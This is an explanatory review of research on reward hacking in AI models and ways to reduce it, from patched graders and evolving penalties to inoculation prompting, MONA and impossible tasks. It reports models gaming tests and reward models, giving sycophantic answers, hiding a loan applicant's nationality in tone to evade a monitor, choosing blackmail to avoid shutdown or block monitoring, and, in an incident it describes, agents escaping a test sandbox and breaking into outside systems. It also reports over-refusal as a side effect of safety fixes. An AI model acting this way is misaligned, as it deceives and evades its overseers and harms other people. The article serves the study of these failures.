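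The checks did not test whether Gemini correctly classified plans as obeying or breaking a patch. An error could make a banned exploit look new, or cause an honest plan to be counted as a failure.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to exploit Gemini's habits instead of the rules. They showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It chose correctly 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, which they took as evidence that it was not simply exploiting the simulator. But training can reinforce a habit that a model cannot explain or predict, and one might also expect a model that understood the loopholes to recognise the higher-scoring plan. The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world economic damage.

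### Patching the wording or the mechanism

Many of Gemini's patches addressed the way an exploit had earned points but left its mechanism intact. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the model adjusted its plans to fit the wording of each patch but kept the same scheme.

Suppose a school is funded according to its graduation rate, and 80 of its 100 students graduate. If the school persuades 10 of the 20 who would not graduate to leave early and stops counting them, its rate rises to about 89 percent. A patch might forbid staff from advising students to leave, but the school could then transfer them elsewhere. A mechanism fix would count everyone who enrolled, which keeps the rate at 80 percent whichever method the school uses. Germany's 2012 rule that a bank could certify only tax it had withheld itself was a fix of this kind.

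In SocioHack, Gemini wrote each patch in response to a particular exploit, so the results may reflect Gemini's narrow drafting more than a limit on patches in general. The experiment also did not test a broad standard that rejects any plan that defeats a rule's purpose, so it does not show whether such a standard would work better than patches.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *can we rely on law*, recommends combining precise rules with broad standards. It warns that by the time a precise rule takes effect, newer AI models may already have found gaps in it. AI could also help many people produce plausible workarounds, each needing its own hearing under a broad standard. The reply describes the most effective ways to reduce loopholes as close monitoring and restrictive licensing, which bans everything that a regulator has not specifically allowed.

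Better evidence on mechanism fixes comes from the programs that grade AI systems on computing tasks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model attack a grader and another repair it after each successful attack. Before they accepted a repair, they checked that an honest solution still passed, a step that SocioHack lacks.

Repairs cut the success rate of previously published exploits from 62 percent to 0 on KernelBench, which tests whether AI systems can write fast code for graphics chips, but only from 50 to 39 percent on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks. The KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a single repair can protect them all, whereas Terminal Bench tasks need many separate checks. The KernelBench repairs also blocked one legitimate way of loading code, which went unnoticed because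 the valid solution used for checking did not load code that way.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, began with a mechanism fix, moving the grader to a separate environment and copying over only the files it needed to assess, so an AI system could no longer tamper with the grader directly. They then ran repeated attacks and repairs. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

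| Grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with access to the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolated and repeatedly repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation blocked most of the published exploits and barely affected honest work. It did little to stop an attacker who could read the grader's code and look for weaknesses in its checks. Repeated patching reduced the success rate of those attacks to 63.1 percent. Collecting up to 15 exploits and then making one repair, with similar safeguards for honest work, resulted in a rate of 83.3 percent. Patching one exploit at a time worked better here because each new attack tested the latest repair.

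Developers also use isolation in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading the model's code in a separate environment and removing project history that might have revealed the answers. In the two studies of repaired graders, the attackers were existing models instructed to cheat. Neither study trained a model against the repaired graders, so it is unknown whether training would have made the remaining exploits more common.

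## Penalising exploits as they are found during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept training a model while they patched its reward, which the studies of repaired graders did not do. The tasks were counselling and story writing. The reward came from a reward model because no program can check whether a counsellor's reply is right.

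### How a reward model goes wrong

A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, each with a human judgement of which reply is better. It gives every reply a score r, and its training adjusts the scores to predict the judgements as well as possible. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

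Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 point means 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent.

The model that trains on this score writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. But the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons and can pick up features that often accompany good replies without making them good. If psychologists tend to prefer replies that acknowledge what a patient has said, the reward model may give points to any reply that opens with an acknowledgement. A model trained on those points will then open every reply that way.

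Baldo and colleagues saw this in both tasks. Their counselling reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. After 200 training steps with its score as the only reward, about 60 percent of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In story writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

### Writing penalties while the model trains

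Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts points for bad habits:

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

By the preference formula, a lead of half a point means a 62 percent chance that people prefer the reply. One penalty therefore cancels a small advantage, and several can cancel a large one. Suppose the model writes four replies to a patient:

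| Reply | Score | Penalties triggered | Reward | Score minus group average | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 3 | 0.9 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| B | 1.8 | 1 | 1.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Without penalties, training would push the model mainly towards replies like A. With them, it pushes towards replies like C.

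Only differences in reward within a group affect training. If all four replies triggered the same penalty, each reward and the group average would fall by 0.5, and the penalty would have no effect. Developers therefore have to add a penalty while some replies still lack the habit.

Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 read 32 recent replies with their scores and looked for faults in the higher-scoring ones. It could add one penalty at a time, and only if it found the fault in replies to at least two prompts. A check rejected penalties that duplicated existing ones. A smaller, faster model then compared every new reply with the current list of penalties. A penalty left the list once none of the sampled replies triggered it.

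In the counselling task this produced 20 penalties, the first at step 5 and the last at step 187. They covered habits such as asking several questions at once, opening with filler, offering a list of options, and explaining how a technique works when nobody asked. The story-writing task produced 15, including one for villains who change their minds after a short speech.

### What the penalties achieved

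Baldo and colleagues measured quality with benchmarks not used in training. For counselling, the model held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, and another model rated the conversations from 1 to 6. The story benchmark is scored from 0 to 100. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Reward | Counselling: best | Counselling: late | Stories: best | Stories: late |
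|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The penalties prevented most of the fall. However, a developer watching the benchmark could have stopped the unpenalised counselling run at its best point. Late in training, the penalised run scored 0.45 points higher than the unpenalised run, but 0.15 points higher than the unpenalised run at its best.

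GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and rated the benchmark conversations, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the faults on its own list. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations and put the late gap at 0.46 and 0.64, which makes such a bias unlikely. No other models checked the story scores. The counselling gain was largest for natural, unformulaic language (from 2.52 to 3.66), which is close to what the penalties targeted, and smallest for clinical accuracy (from 3.54 to 3.73). Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

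Some habits that had been fairly rare to begin with, such as heavy use of dashes and repeated reassurance that an exercise would be easy, disappeared within a few steps. The most common habits, such as stacked questions and conversational filler, became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end.

Baldo and colleagues checked replies from both final models against all 20 penalties. Over 90 percent of the unpenalised model's replies triggered at least one, and the average was more than four per reply. The penalised model's replies averaged fewer than two. GLM 5.2 had compiled the penalties from the penalised run, so the list includes the substitutes it found after the early penalties took effect. This count and the benchmark scores both suggest that the penalties suppressed exploits, with some displacement during training.

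The list of penalties may contain an example of displacement. Five of the 20 penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. The model may have kept finding versions of these explanations that the existing wording did not cover, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. Or GLM 5.2 may have described one habit five times, and the duplicate check missed the repetition. To tell which happened, researchers would have to repeat the run without the earlier penalties.

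The unpenalised model's habits also spread to the reasoning it writes before its answer, although the reward model did not score that reasoning. In story writing, the share of reasoning that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent. Developers read such reasoning to see what a model is doing, and penalising a model for stating that it intends to cheat can teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating.

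### Why retraining the reward model once was not enough

A developer would need the same list of exploits, with examples of each, to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair matched a good reply with one that triggered at least one penalty. They then trained the counselling model from the start on the new reward model's score.

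The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it produced 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20. Some were certainly new, such as one for ending a conversation with a curt "Night.", almost the opposite of the earlier padding. But at least six of the 15 closely resemble old ones, including penalties for stacked questions, option menus and restating the patient's words before asking a question. The repair therefore seems to have displaced some exploits and failed to remove others. Counting the original 20 habits in the new model's replies would show how much of each happened.

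Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. The added pairs could only illustrate faults from the earlier run. As the new model's replies changed, the reward model again had to score text unlike its examples, and its errors went uncorrected. With Dynalize, GLM 5.2 read the new replies every five steps and could penalise a habit before it appeared in all of them. It was still adding penalties near the end, so new exploits were still appearing, but the penalties only had to keep up with them for 200 steps.

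The penalties were also more direct. Each took off a fixed half point whenever the judge detected the fault, whereas a reward model has to learn from examples what is wrong with a reply and how much it matters. The examples may also have taught the reward model some new errors, because the good reply in each pair had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. If that original model scored replies with a fault not yet on the list too highly, the added pairs could present the fault as a strength.

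A standard accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The original reward model picked the preferred reply in 78.48 percent of test pairs and the retrained one in 78.61 percent. Such a test provides little information about how a reward model scores the unusual replies that another model finds when it is trained for a high score.

Repeated retraining might have worked better, but Baldo and colleagues did not test it, and it would take a lot of computation if each round meant restarting the counselling model's training. Dynalize instead adds work throughout training, because a judge must read every reply. It also cannot act on a habit until the habit has appeared.

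The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two other forms of continuous patching. Code that passed its tests received no reward if a judge model classed it as a successful hack, and the developers removed tasks when a training run revealed new hacks in them. Removing a task ends the exploit there, but the model also loses whatever it could have learned from solving the task honestly. The developers had nearly a million tasks, so they could do without some.

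### Can a model learn the general rule?

In reply to the nearest unblocked strategy argument, Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI might learn what a series of patches has in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, a red one and a black one, and they forbid each colour in turn. A robot that treated these bans as examples could infer that it should not break any vases. Even the first ban requires some generalising, since the robot has to recognise white vases in any place and any light. Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches would lead an AI to restrictions that nobody had written down, but he worried that it might learn to manipulate people instead.

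The idea that a model will learn a general rule from penalties for individual exploits is most plausible when the rule is simpler than a list of cases. "Do not break vases", for example, is simpler than a list of the colours of vase that must not be broken. But "do not cheat where the checker can detect it" fits a set of penalties as well as "do not cheat" does, and may be no harder to learn.

The counselling run is a small piece of evidence against Armstrong. By step 30 the list already included penalties for overlong questions, unrequested explanations and lengthy restatements, which are all forms of padding. The habit of starting with "Okay" still spread as fast as without penalties, and slowed only when a penalty explicitly covered it.

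Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Countdown-Code*, because they penalised cheating in one setting and measured it in another. Their model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It could edit both its answer file and the file containing the test, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything.

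The researchers first trained the model on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which about 1.2 percent happened to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the test. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in more than 96 percent of cases. In further runs, they lowered the reward for cheating by a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75:

| Result | Reward |
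|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 1 |
| Passes by cheating | 1 − p |
| Fails the test | 0 |

If the model solves a share s of the puzzles it attempts honestly, its average reward is s for honest attempts and 1 − p for cheating, where p is the penalty. Honest attempts therefore earn more only if the model solves more than 75 percent of the puzzles under the smallest penalty, or more than 25 percent under the largest. Even under the largest penalty, cheating earns more than failing, so the model still gains by cheating on puzzles it can't solve. That may be why the penalties reduced cheating to below 20 percent without always ending it.

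Khalifa and colleagues then gave the model ordinary programming problems from two collections it had not trained on. They measured cheating as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On HumanEval this share was 0.38 after training without a penalty and 0.15 after training with the largest one. On the harder LeetCodeDataset it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. In the puzzles the model had cheated by rewriting the test, but in the programming problems it wrote code that returned the answers the visible tests expected, so penalising one form of cheating had also reduced another.

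This only partly supports Armstrong's idea. The rate on HumanEval before any of this training was 0.03, so even the largest penalty left it five times as high. The model also may not have inferred a general rule against cheating. Training without penalties had strengthened cheating and spread it to new problems, so the penalties may simply have left less of it to spread. The penalty was also broader than a ban on white vases, because every way of cheating at the puzzles involved tampering with a file, and a simple comparison of the files could catch them all. Khalifa and colleagues tested the penalties' wider effect on only one model.

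Penalties preserved honest performance better than the other measures tried during reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to use the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards, temporarily reduced honest performance. A strict written prohibition reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero. Removing the cheating examples before training began worked best, with cheating staying near zero and the model solving about 78 percent of the puzzles. That requires someone to check every example for cheating, which is easy with arithmetic and much harder with counselling.

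### Fixing one failure at a time

In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested on a larger scale whether fixes carry over. They had teams of AI agents devise training methods for small language models, with each team working on one of ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for the failure, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. The evaluation also disqualified methods that harmed general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

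The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results when the same failure was tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

They did this far less reliably when the agents worked from a single benchmark. One team working on hidden instructions closed 70.9 percent of the gap on its own benchmark. Its method scored −11.9 and 2.0 percent on two others, but 69.4 percent on a fourth. Three teams working on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) each improved on their own benchmark, but their best methods made almost no difference on average across three unseen benchmarks. This fits Armstrong's expectation that a learner needs varied examples. With a single benchmark, the easiest improvement may be specific to that benchmark.

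The runs on single failures did not measure the other nine, so it is harder to tell whether a fix causes new faults. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another. For instance, training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. They therefore also ran agents for a week on two larger models, scoring ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. Of the 567 versions the agents produced, 257 improved on all ten. A rule against making any of the ten significantly worse was broken only twice.

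The main side effect, refusing harmless requests, contributed to 153 of the 163 rejections. On one of the larger models, the highest-scoring version closed 48 percent of the safety gap but refused too much, while the best acceptable version closed about 22 percent. Without a check on refusals, the agents could have reported the higher figure for a model that gave fewer harmful answers but more unhelpful ones. These runs do not show what happens when a developer fixes one failure without watching the rest, since the agents had a reason to avoid harming any of the ten.

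The agents were also optimizers, and Chen and colleagues found that some of them cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts in the main study. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

### Training an exploit-finder and an auditor together

Dynalize responds to exploits only after they appear. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for them beforehand by training two opponents, the Hacker and the Auditor. The Hacker is a language model rewarded for scoring well with a fixed reward model without being caught. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity, which can differ between two replies with the same score, to estimate the probability that a reply is genuine. It learns to recognise the Hacker's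 methods as they change, and it also trains on older exploits so that it does not forget them.

The researchers then train a third model, using the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious replies:

reward = r × a<sup>γ</sup>

Here a is the Auditor's estimate and γ sets how severe the reduction is. In one test, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine replies and 0.21 for exploits. At these averages, with γ at 2, a genuine reply would keep 79 percent of its score and an exploit about 4 percent. The formula assumes positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

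Beigi and colleagues compared this with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens (word fragments) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
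| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did better than the retrained reward model on all three, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Retraining still removed much of the exploitation, so a single repair can be worthwhile even if incomplete.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to continuous checking, and call the retrained reward model a one-time fix that a model can eventually get around. But the Auditor does not change during the final training either. It was patched earlier, over many rounds against a Hacker that adapted to each improvement. It also had access to the reward model's internal activity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those rounds. In longer training, a model might find exploits that the Hacker had missed, and a fixed Auditor could not learn to catch them.

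Exploits and defences both carried over between tasks, though unevenly. Training a Hacker only on gaming code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached with an Auditor trained on length. The same Auditor helped much less with code, lowering gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to 19.6 percent.

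## Changing what the model is rewarded for or learns from cheating

Evolving penalties and trained auditors have to keep up with each new exploit a model finds. Developers can instead change what a model learns from cheating, which values it learns beforehand, which results earn reward, or whether honest work can succeed. These methods are closer to incentive changes, like the fiduciary rule for retirement advice. Any of them could create a new measure for the model to game.

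### What a model learns from cheating

Suppose training rewards a model for writing a program that quits before its tests can run. The model may learn only that trick, or it may learn a broader lesson, such as that its users' wishes don't matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found evidence of a broader lesson in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (RL stands for reinforcement learning).

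The original experiment used coding tasks with loopholes, taken from Anthropic's own training process. The models learned about the loopholes either from their instructions or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers that researchers add to a model's training data. In March 2026 a team at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with publicly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes three exploits. One ended the program before the tests could fail, another created an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, and the third altered the testing software so that it reported every test as passed.

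Anthropic's models learned to cheat and then behaved badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. One explanation is that the text a language model first trains on links cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, so rewarding the model for cheating may strengthen them all.

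Another drawback of patching exploits one at a time is that even if a patch ends an exploit, whatever else the model learned from using it may remain.

### Inoculation prompting

If the spread comes from a link between cheating and bad intentions, breaking that link might prevent it. Inoculation prompting is meant to do this by telling the model, during training only, that the shortcut is acceptable. Permission changes what the act implies about intentions, just as opening a door at the owner's request doesn't suggest that a locksmith is dishonest, even though a burglar might open it the same way.

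According to Jose and Stastny, this was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. With it, the models kept cheating but did not become misaligned more widely.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems and altered the tests to expect wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and its instructions hinted at both exploits. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, its cheating rate reached almost 100 percent.

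The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. One tested whether the model would use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and another whether it would frame a human colleague to gain a larger role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the model also learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat.

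Misalignment also stayed low when the researchers closed the loopholes before training. Closing a known loophole is therefore better than inoculation, because it also prevents the cheating. Inoculation is more useful against loopholes that developers have not found, if a general instruction can cover them. Whether one can is uncertain, since Jose and Stastny cite earlier evidence that complex traits require specific prompts.

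Golechha and colleagues had less consistent results. They trained four models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and told the models about the exploits but asked them not to cheat. All four learned to cheat under most training settings. In four of the most misaligned runs, the models misbehaved in an average of 4.0 to 6.4 percent of tests. When the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents, the average was 5.7 to 12.8 percent in the runs where they learned to cheat. Much of this misbehavior came from the test about framing a colleague, which one model failed 65 percent of the time. Another attempt used reinforcement learning on more varied coding tasks, without synthetic documents, and produced frequent cheating but almost no wider misalignment.

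Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the instructions on a small model, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The model learned to cheat under all of them, and soonest when the instructions asked it to. On two tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each version only once and there was little misalignment to prevent.

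The result is also hard to interpret because these runs penalised the model for drifting from its original outputs. In another run with this penalty, a model often described an honest attempt in its reasoning and then cheated. Such reasoning can make misalignment harder to detect.

Khalifa and colleagues found a clearer effect on cheating itself. Their inoculation prompt told two models exactly how to make the test accept any answer. The models cheated in nearly 100 percent of cases with the prompt and almost never without it. The instruction was so specific that the models may have learned to cheat only when it was present.

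The contrast is also a reason for caution, because the models still used the exploit when the prompt called for it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) objects that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. The model would then behave well in a test without the trigger, but a user whose request resembled the training instruction might bring the bad behaviour back.

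Inoculation prompting adds no new score for the model to game. Its main risk is that developers will mistake good behaviour under one set of prompts for good behaviour in general.

### Training on values and reasons

A prompt can inoculate a model only during training that the developer controls, so Jose and Stastny tested whether synthetic documents could inoculate it in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After training on these, the model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view in debates and approved of its own cheating.

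The documents seemed to have worked until the model went through the same reinforcement learning as before. The four runs with documents then had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. Every run with documents was therefore worse than every run without them. Chance alone would put the four highest scores in the documents group about 0.8 percent of the time (1 in 126).

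Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more likely to fail the blackmail test. The gap remained when the researchers left that test out. They suggest that the documents, which were meant to weaken the link between reward hacking and misalignment, strengthened it.

Documents did create a new link in another experiment, where about 19,000 of them described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can add an association more easily than override one. They tested only one model, and their documents were a tiny amount of text compared with its original training data.

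Anthropic trains its models on similar material at a larger scale. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. According to Jose and Stastny, the constitution includes a form of inoculation prompting.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how such training affects harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, chose blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, while Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and later Claude models never did.

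Anthropic settled on training examples that were less like the test. In these, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model learns to give thoughtful advice. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma, so good results require the lesson to carry over to a different kind of situation. Training on the test's own dilemmas would resemble a patch, because the model might learn only how to respond to those dilemmas.

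CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) reports that misbehaviour fell from 22 to 15 and then 3 percent in one set of results, and from 65 to 19 percent in another. The second drop appears to be the 3.4-fold reduction that the blog ice-ice-bear (2026) attributes to training data unrelated to the test.

The improvement also lasted through some further training. ice-ice-bear describes how Anthropic prepared several versions of a small model with different initial data, then trained them for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. The versions that were better aligned at the start were still better aligned afterward on all three measures.

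This was a fairly gentle test, because the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas training on an exploitable coding task can reward cheating. Jose and Stastny cite research at OpenAI by Tomek Korbak and colleagues that found less lasting benefits. The effects of training on documents about alignment often did not survive further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

Learning from written examples alone does not give a model a score to maximise. Developers introduce a measure when they choose the training data that produces the best test results, or when they reward answers that a judge model rates as faithful to the constitution. A model might then learn to behave well mainly in tests. Golechha and colleagues found a hint of this in one model that had learned to cheat. Telling it that it was in an evaluation reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically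 did. The effect was small, and they tried this on only two models.

### Judging each step before the outcome is known

Training on values leaves the reward itself unchanged. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed changing how reward influences a model's earlier actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. This teaches a model to plan, but it can also teach it to prepare an exploit several steps ahead. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward at step i and T is the last step, training favours the action at step i that leads to the highest expected value of

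r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i+1</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>

although later rewards may count for less. MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

r<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup> + r<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>

Here r<sub>i</sub><sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A model can still carry out a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

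In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The model could therefore make the coding easier by writing tests that were correct but very simple. Suppose the rewards were as follows:

| | Thorough tests | Very simple tests |
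|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the simple tests, but under MONA they have no advantage. This works even though the overseer never noticed the exploit, whereas somebody would have had to notice it in order to patch it.

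Over ten runs of each method, the model with ordinary training learned to write simple tests and earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, even though both methods used the same reward information.

In the next experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

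With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

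The penalty probably did not cause the model to move the information from plain words into tone, although the change looks like displacement. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The last experiment used a simulated grid adapted from a toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. Each box earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so the agent could score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the agent trained with MONA did not. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the agent had to plan over more steps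 to complete the task reliably. Even with very inaccurate estimates, some planning lengths produced good performance without the exploit.

MONA's main drawback is that a model cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. AlphaGo probably would not have learned that move under MONA, because a human overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose exploits developers could still detect and patch. Their tests were also small, since two had only two steps and the third used a simple grid.

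An agent can game approval too. Farquhar and colleagues proved that under MONA an agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later rewards, so it may still gain by making a bad action look good. The coding model, for instance, could copy the expected answers into its code, which takes only one step. Under MONA, the overseer has to judge a single step rather than detect a long scheme, which is usually easier.

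This advantage disappears if approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of a model made the decision after each rewrite, and the outcome determined the approval. The model in training learned to signal the nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its summary, so the exploit returned.

### Tasks that only cheating can complete

An agent that cannot succeed honestly can earn reward only by cheating. Suppose a model makes six attempts at an impossible task. Five are honest and earn 0, and one cheats undetected and earns 1. The average is 1/6, so the cheating attempt is 0.83 above average and each honest attempt is 0.17 below. Training that compares each attempt with the group average will therefore favour only cheating. If the task had been possible and three of the honest attempts had succeeded, those three and the cheating attempt would each have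 been 0.33 above average, so training would have strengthened honest work too.

Jose and Stastny used this effect when they altered their tests to reject correct programs. It can also arise by accident, for example when a developer leaves out a file the task requires.

Impossible tasks contributed to a serious incident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Much of this was an attempt to find the test answers. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many shared discoveries on an improvised message board.

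Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake, though an unsolved task may only be very hard.

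Impossible tasks were only one cause. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced searches for hidden files and grading code, making them more common. The company had also left out safeguards used in its public products. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. Some agents facing the same test refused to take part.

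The puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues suggest that making every task solvable would help prevent cheating but would not be enough. The stronger model that supplied their training examples occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. But during reinforcement learning, some of the models they trained began cheating on puzzles they could previously solve. Once a model has a reliable exploit, an honest solution may be possible but less likely than the exploit to earn the reward.

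One proposed remedy is to let agents appeal when they find a task impossible. An agent could stop work and provide evidence that is easy to check, such as the name of a missing file. A separate judge would consider the appeal and pass difficult cases to a more powerful judge or a person. If the appeal succeeded, the attempt would no longer count as a failure. In the example of six attempts, the developer could also discard the other five, including the one that cheated, which would then receive no reward.

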